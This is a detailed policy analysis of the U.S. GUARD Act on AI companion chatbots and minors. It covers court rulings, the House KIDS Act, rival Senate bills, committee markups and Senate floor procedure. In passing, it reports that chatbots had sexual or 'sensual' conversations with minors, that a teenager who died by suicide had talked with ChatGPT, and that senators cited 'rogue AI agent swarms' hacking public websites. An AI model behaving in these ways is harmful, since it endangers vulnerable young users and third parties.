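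Recent court decisions on other age-related laws are mixed. By April 2026 NetChoice had won permanent orders against age-check laws in Ohio, Arkansas and Louisiana. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Virginia temporarily blocked daily limits on minors' use of social media in February. But the Supreme Court let Mississippi start checking the ages of social media users in August 2025, according to WBHM's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect*, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Roth's *Supreme Court opens door to social media age-gating in US*.

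The most encouraging case for the sponsors concerns a Texas law that requires app stores to check ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals put that order on hold in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The judges reasoned that app downloads are commercial transactions, which get less protection than other speech, and that the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court left the appeals court's order in place on 6 July, according to *Supreme Court Won't Block Texas App Store Age Verification Law* (Chung, 2026).

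This gives the GUARD Act only limited support. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Texas law is constitutional, and one of the three appeals judges agreed only with the result. The GUARD Act also gives parents no role, whereas the Texas law gives them the final say. And the Texas law applies when someone downloads an app, not because of the conversations that follow, as the GUARD Act does. Opponents could also sue outside the Fifth Circuit, where judges would not have to follow that court's reasoning.

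### The two criminal offenses

The committee's amendments made both offenses more likely to survive a court challenge. The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* criticized the introduced text for punishing chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain speech, and the amended text uses neither word. Both offenses also require knowledge or recklessness, which matters because the Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it.

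The sexual-content offense is easier to defend. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) explains that a law may punish chatbot output that the First Amendment doesn't protect, which includes material that is obscene for minors when the audience is a child. The bill may cover slightly more than that, because it has no exemption for material with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors, as the Texas law in *Paxton* did. A love scene written for a 17-year-old's literature project could therefore become a test case, and a court might protect it without striking down the whole offense.

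This offense could also bring back some of the age checks that the committee removed. A company whose general assistant writes erotica for adults would need some way to tell which users are minors, since ignoring the question might count as recklessness. The company could avoid this by having the assistant refuse to write erotica for anyone, but adults would then lose access to lawful material.

The violence offense is harder to predict, because much talk about suicide is protected speech. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. The GUARD Act's "induces" falls between encouraging and assisting. Prosecutors would have their strongest case where a chatbot pressed a particular child to act, and a much weaker one where it discussed suicide sympathetically.

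In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media companies from using features they knew could cause harm, because it covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The GUARD Act's offenses are limited to specific acts, so they cover less but should be easier to defend. Both offenses now protect only minors, although Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the bill would protect "vulnerable people of all ages".

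### The "compelling interest" finding and the severability clause

The bill's finding of "a compelling governmental interest" echoes the strict-scrutiny test. The finding shows why Congress acted but doesn't bind a court, and it helps mainly with the part of the test that the government would probably pass anyway. The trial judge in *Paxton*, for example, accepted that Texas had a compelling interest but still blocked its law because less restrictive measures were available. Studies and expert evidence would help the government more, but neither the findings nor a committee report supplies any.

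The severability clause, which would keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part, is more useful. The Fifth Circuit treats such clauses as binding if the rest of the law can work on its own, and the two offenses and the notices easily could. The clause also covers individual applications of the act, so a judge could exempt a history tutor with a persona and leave the ban in place for romance apps.

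To get a whole provision struck down, opponents would have to meet the high standard in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media laws, by showing that the provision's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An early victory might also protect only the companies that sued. The Fifth Circuit said that the trial judge in the app-store case had probably gone too far by barring Texas from enforcing its law against anyone. If NetChoice won an early order protecting only its members, a small companion-chatbot company outside the group might still have to check its users' ages.

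## What has the House done?

The House has taken no known action on H.R. 8623, its version of the GUARD Act, since sending it to two committees on the day it was introduced. On 29 June 2026, the House passed a different measure, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), H.R. 7757, by 267 votes to 117. That package has some rules for chatbots, but it would not bar minors from using AI companions or require chatbot companies to check users' ages.

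### H.R. 8623 and its sponsors

Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced H.R. 8623 on 30 April with one cosponsor, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. In *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), published by his office, he said that the country's AI agenda should break barriers and protect children from "addictive and manipulative technology". He wanted to keep minors away from chatbots that imitate romance and friendship.

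In *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from her office, Representative Valerie Foushee said that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots". Her own bill, however, would still let a 15-year-old use any chatbot that isn't a companion, after an age check.

Both offices cited a June 2025 advisory from the American Psychological Association, which said that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy or intent and may mistake simulated empathy for real understanding. They also pointed out that nearly all major chatbot companies bar unsupervised children under 13 in their terms of service but do too little to protect children from harmful and sexual content. That is a reasonable argument for checking ages, but a weaker one for extending the ban up to 18.

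Groups endorsing the House bill included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Young People's Alliance and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. By 10 August the legislative tracker BillTrack50 listed seven cosponsors: Democrats Foushee, Brendan Boyle and Angie Craig, and Republicans Chuck Edwards, Mike Lawler, Burgess Owens and Jimmy Patronis. Counting Moore, that is eight of the House's 435 members, whereas Hawley and his cosponsors make up a fifth of the Senate.

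### Which Senate text does the House bill follow?

H.R. 8623 follows the Senate bill as introduced, not the version the Senate Judiciary Committee approved on the same day. As filed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the older wording on each of the main points the committee changed. Most importantly, it would require an account and an age check for every user of every AI chatbot. It also keeps the design-based definition of a companion, the broader "poses a risk" offense and the lower penalties.

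The reason is probably timing. The Senate committee released its narrower text only after the markup, and by then Moore's office must have had a bill ready to file. Nothing suggests that Moore and Foushee considered the narrower text and rejected it.

The Senate committee largely addressed the complaints about ordinary chatbots, but they still apply in full to H.R. 8623. If the House Judiciary Committee took up the bill, it could replace the text with the Senate committee's version. Without that change, the two companion bills would regulate very different numbers of people.

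The summaries in the sponsors' press releases list the companion ban, the disclosures and new criminal penalties, but not the age checks for all chatbot users. They also describe the penalties as applying to companies that let minors use AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content. But the offense in the bill covers any AI chatbot, and a prosecutor would not have to show that a minor had used the chatbot.

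### What does referral to two committees mean?

The House referred H.R. 8623 to the Judiciary Committee, which takes the lead because it was named first, and to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Each may consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction, for a period the Speaker can set later. Judiciary was probably named first because the bill would add two crimes to the federal criminal code. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and the internet, so it would have a claim to the rules on accounts, age checks and notices.

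Normally both committees must finish with a bill before it goes to the floor. The second committee can waive its turn, which chairs often arrange by exchanging letters, or the Speaker can set a deadline for it. A double referral gives each chair a chance to stop a bill by doing nothing. House leaders can avoid this by suspending the rules and bringing a bill straight to the floor.

A bill referred to two committees can still pass the House, as the KIDS Act did. It went to the same two committees as the GUARD Act, in the opposite order, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), and passed less than four months after its introduction on 3 March. But its sponsor, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs Energy and Commerce, the lead committee for that bill, while Moore chairs neither of the committees that have his. Zweifel-Keegan reported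 in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders took the bill directly to the floor once Guthrie had a compromise.

On 10 August, BillTrack50 still listed the 30 April referral as the last action on H.R. 8623. No report has surfaced of a hearing, markup or vote on the bill between then and 6 December, but that is the only evidence that none took place.

### How the KIDS Act passed

Energy and Commerce approved a version of the KIDS Act in March, on a party-line vote. Guthrie then negotiated with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, and the two announced a new text on 22 June. A week later the House debated it under suspension of the rules. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that ten members spoke, all in favor, and that none mentioned the GUARD Act.

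The House passed the bill with 267 of the 384 votes cast, eleven more than the 256 needed to meet the two-thirds requirement, although Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported that the House "overwhelmingly" passed it.

Most of the package concerns social media, online games, pornography sites and children's data. Its chatbot rules come from an earlier bill by Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the SAFE BOTs Act, according to a summary from Guthrie's office, *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*. They apply when a chatbot provider knows, or should have known, that a user is under 17. The provider would have to:

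- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system, at their first interaction and whenever the user asks;
- give details of a crisis hotline when the user brings up suicide;
- have the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted use;
- adopt reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation and the promotion of drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling.

A chatbot also could not tell a minor that it is a licensed professional, "unless such statement is true". A website would not count as a chatbot provider just because it has a chat function that is incidental to its main purpose. This covers the case of a shop's customer service bot more clearly than either Senate text of the GUARD Act does.

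The House package would also have the National Institutes of Health run a four-year study of the benefits and risks of chatbots for minors' mental health, and have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish advice for parents, teachers and children. The GUARD Act's Senate sponsors, by contrast, regard the harm as established and want to keep minors off AI companions now.

### How do the chatbot rules compare?

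| Subject | H.R. 8623 | Amended text of S. 3062 | KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a minor | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 17 for the chatbot rules |
| Age checks | All chatbot users | Companion users | None for chatbots |
| Minors' use of companions | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| "Not human" notice | Each conversation, then every 30 minutes | Start of each conversation | First interaction, and when asked |
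| Suicide | A crime to offer a chatbot that encourages it, with knowledge or recklessness | A crime to offer one that induces minors to it, with knowledge or recklessness | Crisis hotline details |
| Penalties | Criminal fines and civil penalties, up to $100,000 each | Criminal fines and civil penalties, up to $250,000 each | Civil penalties under existing FTC law |
| Federal enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | FTC |
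| What state attorneys general can seek | Injunctions | Injunctions | Injunctions, damages and restitution |
| Takes effect | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

The GUARD Act would bar a 16-year-old from using a role-play app. The KIDS Act would let the teenager use it, but the app would have to show one notice, suggest a break if a session ran to three hours, and offer a hotline number if suicide came up. These requirements would not cover 17-year-olds.

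The hotline rule would not have changed much for Adam Raine, since ChatGPT had already referred him to a suicide hotline several times. The KIDS Act doesn't require a company's policies to address self-harm, and it has no equivalent of the GUARD Act's offense for chatbots that induce minors to suicide.

The rule on sexual exploitation is also narrower than it may sound, because the act defines the term through existing federal crimes, such as enticing a minor and child pornography. That definition might not cover a chatbot writing a romantic scene with a 15-year-old, or the "sensual" conversations that Meta's internal rules used to permit.

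The KIDS Act relies on what a company should have known about a user's age. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) says a court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. A company might therefore have to treat a user who kept mentioning ninth-grade homework as a minor. Privacy advocates fear that standards like this will push companies to check everyone's age, although the act says it doesn't require companies to collect age information they don't already have.

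That fear seems weaker for the chatbot rules than for the rest of the package. A chatbot company could easily give notices, hotline numbers and break reminders to all its users without knowing how old anyone is. To comply with the GUARD Act's ban, though, it would have to work out which users are minors so it could exclude them.

The KIDS Act would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. It sets no maximum penalty of its own, so the limit under existing FTC law would apply. That limit was a little over $53,000 per violation in 2025, about a fifth of the amended GUARD Act's maximum. State attorneys general would have more power than under the GUARD Act, because they could recover money for residents as well as stop a violation. They could not sue a company while a federal case over the same violation was pending against it.

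Any constitutional challenge to the KIDS Act would have to begin in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The GUARD Act has no such rule, so its opponents could choose among courts.

### What would happen to state laws?

The KIDS Act would override a state law only where the two conflict. States could still protect minors more strictly, and their laws on contracts, injuries and defective products would remain in force. The Congressional Research Service calls this a "federal floor". If New York's ban on companion chatbots for minors became law, it would very likely survive, because it would protect minors more than the federal rules would.

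One of the main changes that Guthrie and Pallone made concerned the bill's effect on state laws. The March version would have displaced state laws covering similar ground (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). In May, 45 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told Politico that this warning "weighed heavily" in her decision to vote no, though the attorneys general wrote it before the new text appeared.

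Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling". He also said that he and Guthrie intended to let existing lawsuits continue, including those against chatbot providers. That matters to families like the Raines, whose claims rest on state law. According to Bernard, critics still worried that the act would make it harder to sue social media companies over the design of their products. The clause preserving injury and product claims addresses this concern fairly well, and Pallone's remarks would give a judge some evidence of what Congress meant.

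### Why did senators call the package too weak?

The dispute is mostly about social media. The package contains a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the "duty of care" central to the Senate bill of the same name. The Senate bill would require a platform to use reasonable care to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors when designing its features. The House version would require only reasonable policies and procedures that "address" a list of harms, which omits several mental-health harms included in the Senate bill. Under the House version, a company could follow a written policy and still keep a feature it knew was hurting children.

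Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who sponsor the Senate version, called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Blackburn's office. They said that dropping the duty of care would let companies keep treating children as "profit centers". Both cosponsor the GUARD Act, but they didn't mention chatbots or the lack of a companion ban in their statement, and adding one to the House package would not have met their objection.

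Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had joined Blumenthal three days earlier in urging the House to vote no. They feared technology companies would exploit confusion between two bills with the same name. Cantwell said senators would not let "bad legislation with a good title" through. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) that Senate sponsors had declared the House bill "dead" in their chamber. Axios reported in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) that key senators gave it little chance in its current form.

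The House sponsors mostly conceded that the bill could be stronger but argued for passing it anyway. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said she would not tell families to wait for a perfect bill that might never come. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat who worked on the package's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, said she still wanted a duty of care and hoped for more from talks with the Senate. Guthrie called the act a milestone, not "a finish line".

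Nobody in the debate directly defended leaving out the duty of care. Trahan came closest when she praised the bill's protections as "not ones written to be struck down in court". Judges have blocked many state laws on children's internet use, so this is a serious argument, and it would apply more strongly to a ban on companions. But even if the rules hold up in court, they could still be too weak to change what companies do, as critics charge.

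Other opponents thought the package went too far. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, called it a "dangerous" anti-privacy bill. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to rules that would lead people to hand over more personal information whenever they go online. The GUARD Act would face the same complaint in the House because its age checks are mandatory.

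### Have House leaders taken a position on H.R. 8623?

Neither Speaker Mike Johnson, Guthrie, nor Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, is known to have publicly supported or opposed H.R. 8623. House Republicans elected Moore vice chair of their conference for this Congress. That gives him regular access to the people who decide what reaches the floor, but his sponsorship doesn't commit any of them to the bill.

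Guthrie told the House that children's online safety had been "number one" when he and others set the committee's goals early in his time as chair. By his count, the KIDS Act combined thirteen bipartisan proposals from across the House, but the GUARD Act was not among them. His final text appeared almost eight weeks after Moore filed H.R. 8623, so there was time to add a ban on AI companions. However, a ban might have lost votes, and the KIDS Act had only eleven to spare.

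Leaving out the GUARD Act doesn't mean the House opposes it. Congress could pass both bills, since nothing in the KIDS Act would stop a separate federal law from banning minors from AI companions. Some members who voted for the package also expect to do more. Trahan promised to "keep fighting" for safer digital spaces, especially with the rise of AI. The June vote shows that at least 267 House members will accept some federal rules for chatbots, but not how many would vote to keep a 17-year-old off a companion app or to make adults prove their age.

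## What has happened since the bill reached the Senate calendar?

As of 6 December, there has been no known action on S. 3062 since it went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May 2026. There are no known reports of a senator seeking unanimous consent to pass it, anyone filing for cloture, or Thune scheduling a vote. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a rival chatbot bill in August, and its chair, Ted Cruz, blocked two AI bills on the Senate floor in late September.

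Someone may still have tried to pass the GUARD Act (S. 3062) by unanimous consent without the public hearing about it. Before requesting unanimous consent, party leaders usually ask every senator's office privately whether anyone objects. A senator who objects can place a "hold" on the bill, and the leader then normally drops the attempt.

### Hawley's demand for a vote

After the committee approved the bill, Hawley demanded an immediate floor vote and threatened to force one if necessary, Fox News reported. The article includes no response from Thune, and no later response is known. At the markup, Britt asked the leaders of both parties to help pass the bill quickly. Four days later, PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported that the Senate had not yet scheduled a vote.

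Hawley didn't explain how he would force the Senate to act on the bill. He could ask for unanimous consent on the floor without Thune's help, so that any opponent would have to object in public. He could also move to take up the bill, but senators normally leave that to the majority leader, and he would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Or he could try to attach it to a bill already on the floor. There is no sign that he has done any of these.

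In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a different bill, S. 2938. That bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and evaluate risks such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In their letter, which Solender quoted, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. Neither report mentions the GUARD Act.

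The same week, reporters asked Thune and John Barrasso, the Republican whip, about industry warnings over advanced AI. Thune said he was working with Amy Klobuchar on another AI bill, which he considered the "right approach", though he wasn't sure it would get any traction. Barrasso said he didn't see an AI solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote", and pointed to the tight timeline and other priorities. Neither was answering Hawley's demand, but their remarks suggest that the GUARD Act was not the top priority even among AI bills.

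A Senate vote that month wouldn't have brought quick action in the House either. Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November election.

### How many days would a contested bill take?

Suppose Thune started on Monday, 7 December, and the bill's opponents used all the time that Senate rules allow them. If the Senate took the weekend off, the timetable would look like this:

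| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 7 December | Thune moves to take up the bill and files for cloture on that motion |
| Tuesday, 8 December | Waiting day |
| Wednesday, 9 December | First cloture vote, needing 60 senators; up to 30 more hours of debate begin |
| Thursday, 10 December | Simple-majority vote to take up the bill; Thune files for cloture on the bill itself |
| Friday, 11 December | Waiting day |
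| Monday, 14 December | Second cloture vote, needing 60 senators; up to 30 more hours of debate begin |
| Tuesday, 15 December | Votes on the committee's new text and on passage, each by simple majority |

This assumes that the Senate sits through the night on 9 and 14 December, because the 30 hours normally run only while it is in session. With ten-hour days, each 30-hour block would take three days, and the vote on passage would slip to Thursday, 17 December. If Thune also needed cloture on the committee's substitute, that could add as many as 30 more hours.

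The Senate can move faster on bills with support in both parties. If both party leaders and seven other senators from each party sign the first cloture petition, the Senate votes on cloture the next day. If that vote succeeds, it votes immediately on taking up the bill. The GUARD Act has just enough Republican supporters for this, with Hawley and six Republican cosponsors, and it also has thirteen Democratic cosponsors. The vote on passage could then come on Friday, 11 December, again with a night session. But Thune and the Democratic leader would both have to sign the petition, and neither is a cosponsor.

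Even the faster procedure takes a working week. After each successful cloture vote, the Senate has to stay on that subject unless every senator agrees to set it aside, so nominations and spending bills may have to wait. One opponent can make a bill that 90 senators support take several days of floor time instead of a few minutes, but can't defeat it.

That is a serious problem for a bill competing with others on the same subject. The Kids Online Safety Act, which deals mainly with social media, had 75 Senate cosponsors by August, enough to end debate if they all voted for cloture. The GUARD Act has 33 known supporters. If Thune had one week for children's online safety, the social media bill would be the safer choice.

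### Could the bill pass by unanimous consent?

Unanimous consent avoids nearly all of this. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the Senate had already used it in this Congress to pass a related bill, COPPA 2.0, which would update the law on children's online privacy. The GUARD Act could pass the same way only if no senator objected, including those who would like to rewrite it.

Cruz is the most obvious person to object. He voted for the GUARD Act in committee but immediately called for changes, and he has since blocked another bill that he voted for in committee over the summer. That bill, Marsha Blackburn's NO FAKES Act, would let people sue over AI-generated copies of their voice or likeness. Cruz came to the floor to block it when Blackburn asked for unanimous consent to pass it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill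 on the Senate floor* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

Cruz said the NO FAKES Act wasn't ready because of free-speech concerns, such as whether it would cover satire. He told Blackburn, "I am happy to work with you," but said that "at least as of now, I object." Chris Coons, who cosponsors both that bill and the GUARD Act, replied that Congress had no AI bill more ready to pass. He said it had been through hearings and markups and had support from both parties. The GUARD Act's sponsors could make much the same argument for their own bill, but it would not overcome an objection from Cruz.

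The day before, Cruz had blocked another bill, which Raw Story identifies only as an AI safety bill. It may have been S. 2938, since Hawley and Blumenthal had demanded a vote on that bill two weeks earlier. It was probably not the GUARD Act, because the sponsors and the parents' groups would very likely have complained publicly if he had blocked it, and no such complaint has surfaced. Cruz is also not known to have said that he would block the GUARD Act.

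### The bill from Cruz and Schatz

Cruz also has his own bill to promote. He and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 4407* (2026), on 28 April, with John Curtis and Adam Schiff as cosponsors. Schiff was therefore already backing the alternative when he voted for Hawley's GUARD Act in the Judiciary Committee two days later.

Mitchell oversimplified by contrasting the two bills by their age lines, 13 in the CHATBOT Act and 18 in the GUARD Act, because the CHATBOT Act would also restrict teenagers' accounts. Only children under 13 would need a family account, but companies would need verifiable consent from a parent before any minor could create an account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). A teenager's account outside a family account would stay fixed at the most protective settings.

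With a parent's permission, then, a 15-year-old could keep using a companion app, which the GUARD Act would not allow.

Mitchell also reported that the CHATBOT Act would not require companies to verify ages. But a company can't ask a teenager's parents for consent unless it knows the user is a teenager. It could ask for a birth date, which is easy to fake, or verify the user's age. *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, argues that the bill would lead companies to collect more sensitive data about their users. How much more they collected would probably depend on how strictly regulators treated companies when children had lied about their age.

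According to Mitchell, the CHATBOT Act would override state laws that conflict with it but let states pass their own protections for children under 13. If so, it would be more likely to override a state ban on companion chatbots for 16-year-olds than one for 10-year-olds. The GUARD Act would leave both bans in place.

The case of Adam Raine shows a possible advantage of the CHATBOT Act. If his ChatGPT account had been part of a family account, the act would have required the company to notify his parents when he became suicidal. The GUARD Act has no such requirement, and it might not have kept him off ChatGPT either. But notifying parents works only if the company recognizes the danger and the teenager hasn't opened a second account under a false age.

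### Two more Senate bills

Curtis and Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, on 23 June. It would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks and build in safeguards before offering it to children, according to Ripon Advance. The parent who testified as Jane Doe had asked for something similar. Independent auditors would check each company every year, and the public would get a summary of the results.

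The SAFE KIDS Act would also bar chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or make them unhealthily dependent. Like the GUARD Act, it treats emotional attachment as a danger in itself, but it would require companies to change the product rather than keep children away from it. This could be harder to enforce, because it is more difficult to judge whether a sympathetic reply was meant to create dependence than to check whether a company let a 14-year-old use its chatbot.

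The newest of the three is the CHAT Act 2.0, which Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced on 28 July as S. 5154 (U.S. Senate, *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*, 2026). It resembles the GUARD Act more than the other two do because it focuses on companion chatbots and calls for age verification, but it would still let minors use companions within limits. According to News 12 Westchester's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), the chatbots could not hold romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations with minors, generate sexual content, encourage self-harm or pose as humans or licensed professionals.

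Husted and Kim's bill would set separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots, which would address the GUARD Act's lack of exceptions for teaching and therapy. It would also prohibit chatbots from counseling minors in crisis and require chatbots to refer those minors to help.

| Bill | Minors' use of companions | Required age checks | Parents' role | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
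| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Banned | Yes, for companions | None | On the Senate calendar since 11 May |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Allowed with parental consent | None stated | Consent, family accounts and alerts | Approved by the Commerce Committee on 5 August |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Allowed, with limits on emotional design | None known | Alerts, and consent to data sharing | Referred to the Commerce Committee in June |
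| CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) | Allowed, with limits on what chatbots may say | Yes | Controls and alerts | Referred to the Commerce Committee in July |

### The Commerce Committee's August markup

On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved four child-safety measures by voice vote, according to its release *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Two, the CHATBOT Act and Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would regulate chatbots directly. The others were the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill that calls for a study of the risks of toys containing AI and a plan from federal regulators. The agenda did not include the GUARD Act, which another committee handles, or the SAFE KIDS Act.

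The committee replaced the original text of the CHATBOT Act with a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis. It also adopted two amendments from Kim, eight days after Kim and Husted had introduced their own bill. Senators with rival ideas were apparently willing to work on Cruz's bill rather than wait for their own bills to advance, though the release doesn't describe what the changes did.

Cruz told the committee that companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or "facilitating suicidal ideation". The GUARD Act's two criminal offenses address similar harms but depend on whether a company acted knowingly or recklessly, not on whether it made reasonable efforts. A company that took sensible precautions would be fairly safe under either bill. The difference would matter more for a company that had seen warnings and ignored them.

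The committee argued longer over the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can remember what they tell it. As introduced, the bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission set that limit. The committee's version sets it at 30 days unless a parent agrees to a longer period, according to Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. Markey resisted an amendment to drop the cap, warning that chatbots could then permanently remember what children had confided. Cruz argued that parents should be free to choose a longer memory because it could help with things like learning a language, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

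The limit matters for companion chatbots because one that forgets last month's conversations is less able to keep up a relationship. But it wouldn't stop an intense attachment from forming within a few weeks. The committee also weakened the bill by removing individuals' right to sue, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC still welcomed the vote.

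A fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to check users' ages, won a majority of only 15–13, with the parties on opposite sides. Too few senators were there in person for the vote to count under Senate rules, so the committee has to vote again. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she could not support the bill "as written today". All ten Democrats on the Judiciary Committee had voted for the GUARD Act's age checks in April, but the SCREEN Act vote is a reason not to assume that every Democrat outside the Judiciary Committee would accept such checks.

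Industry opposition didn't stop the CHATBOT Act either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed it along with the Kids Online Safety Act and Markey's bill. In a letter before the markup, the association called the bills' standards vague and said parents should remain in charge, using tools they already have. The same companies are unlikely to be more receptive to Hawley's bill, which is more restrictive.

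After the vote, Cruz said the committee would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House, which had passed its own package in June. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the CHATBOT Act since then.

### Could the bills be merged?

Most of the GUARD Act could be combined with any of these bills in one law. Its notices and criminal offenses would not prevent parents from overseeing their children's accounts, and the limits on advertising and memory cover subjects that Hawley's bill doesn't address. At least one advocacy group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, supports the CHATBOT Act, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, and has also endorsed the House version of the GUARD Act.

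The companion ban is harder to combine with Cruz's bill. A company can't exclude every 15-year-old from a companion app and also admit those whose parents consent. The simplest compromise would be for Congress to ban minors from companions and let parents supervise their use of all other chatbots. The sponsors would then have to agree on what counts as a companion, because the definition would determine whether minors were banned from ChatGPT or could use it under parental supervision.

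Congress could also apply the ban only to children under 13, or under 16, and require parental consent for older teenagers. That would move the bill toward Cruz's position and might help it in court, since the government would no longer have to defend excluding 17-year-olds. But Hawley and the parents who campaigned with him want a clear rule for everyone under 18, and neither cutoff would have covered Adam Raine, who was 16.

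Sponsors would also have to settle how the bill would affect state AI laws, because Cruz has long wanted federal law to override them and the GUARD Act would leave stricter ones in force.

Senators have already tried putting the GUARD Act into a larger bill. In April, Mitchell described it as a critical part of Blackburn's broad AI bill. Some members of the Commerce Committee also expect a wider children's package. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew an amendment on mental-health advertising in August, hoping it would be included in such a package later. A package would ease the shortage of floor time because it would need only one slot, but it would also give each senator more provisions to object to.

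For now, the bills compete mainly for floor time and senators' attention. In April, only one bill to protect children from chatbots had cleared committee. Since August there have been others, including one that requires less of adults and gives parents a say. Its sponsor can block any attempt to pass Hawley's bill quickly.

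## By what routes could the bill still become law?

The GUARD Act's best chance is probably in the next Congress, where it would have to be reintroduced. Before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both chambers could still pass it on its own, negotiators could add it to the annual defense policy bill, or party leaders could include it in a larger deal on AI or children's safety. With four weeks left, there is no sign that any of these is happening.

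### Passage on its own

The rules would allow Congress to pass the bill in two days. The Senate could pass S. 3062 by unanimous consent on Monday, 7 December, if neither Ted Cruz nor any other senator objected. The House could then suspend its rules and pass the same text on Tuesday, which would require the consent of Speaker Mike Johnson and the support of two-thirds of the members voting.

Passing the bill by a two-thirds vote would take 290 votes if all 435 House members voted. The House's own child-safety package, the KIDS Act, got 267 votes in June, which was enough only because 384 members voted. The GUARD Act would require more of companies and adults than that package does, so it could easily fall short. Speaker Johnson could bring it up under a procedure that needs only a simple majority, but that would use scarce floor time on a bill that neither House committee is known to have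 examined. The House would also have to take up the Senate's text, because the House version still requires age checks for every chatbot user.

President Trump might also refuse to sign the bill. He had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a bill on stricter voter ID (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Refusing to sign could kill the GUARD Act only through a pocket veto, which would become a risk if the bill reached him after about 22 December.

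### The defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, so senators whose own bills can't get floor time try to attach them to it. Hawley has already done this with a different child-safety bill, the STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act. He announced in July that he had got it into the Senate version, as Mullin (2026) noted in the EFF post *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*. On 17 November Mollenkamp reported that the measure was in the manager's amendment, the bundle of changes that the senators in charge of the defense bill put forward together.

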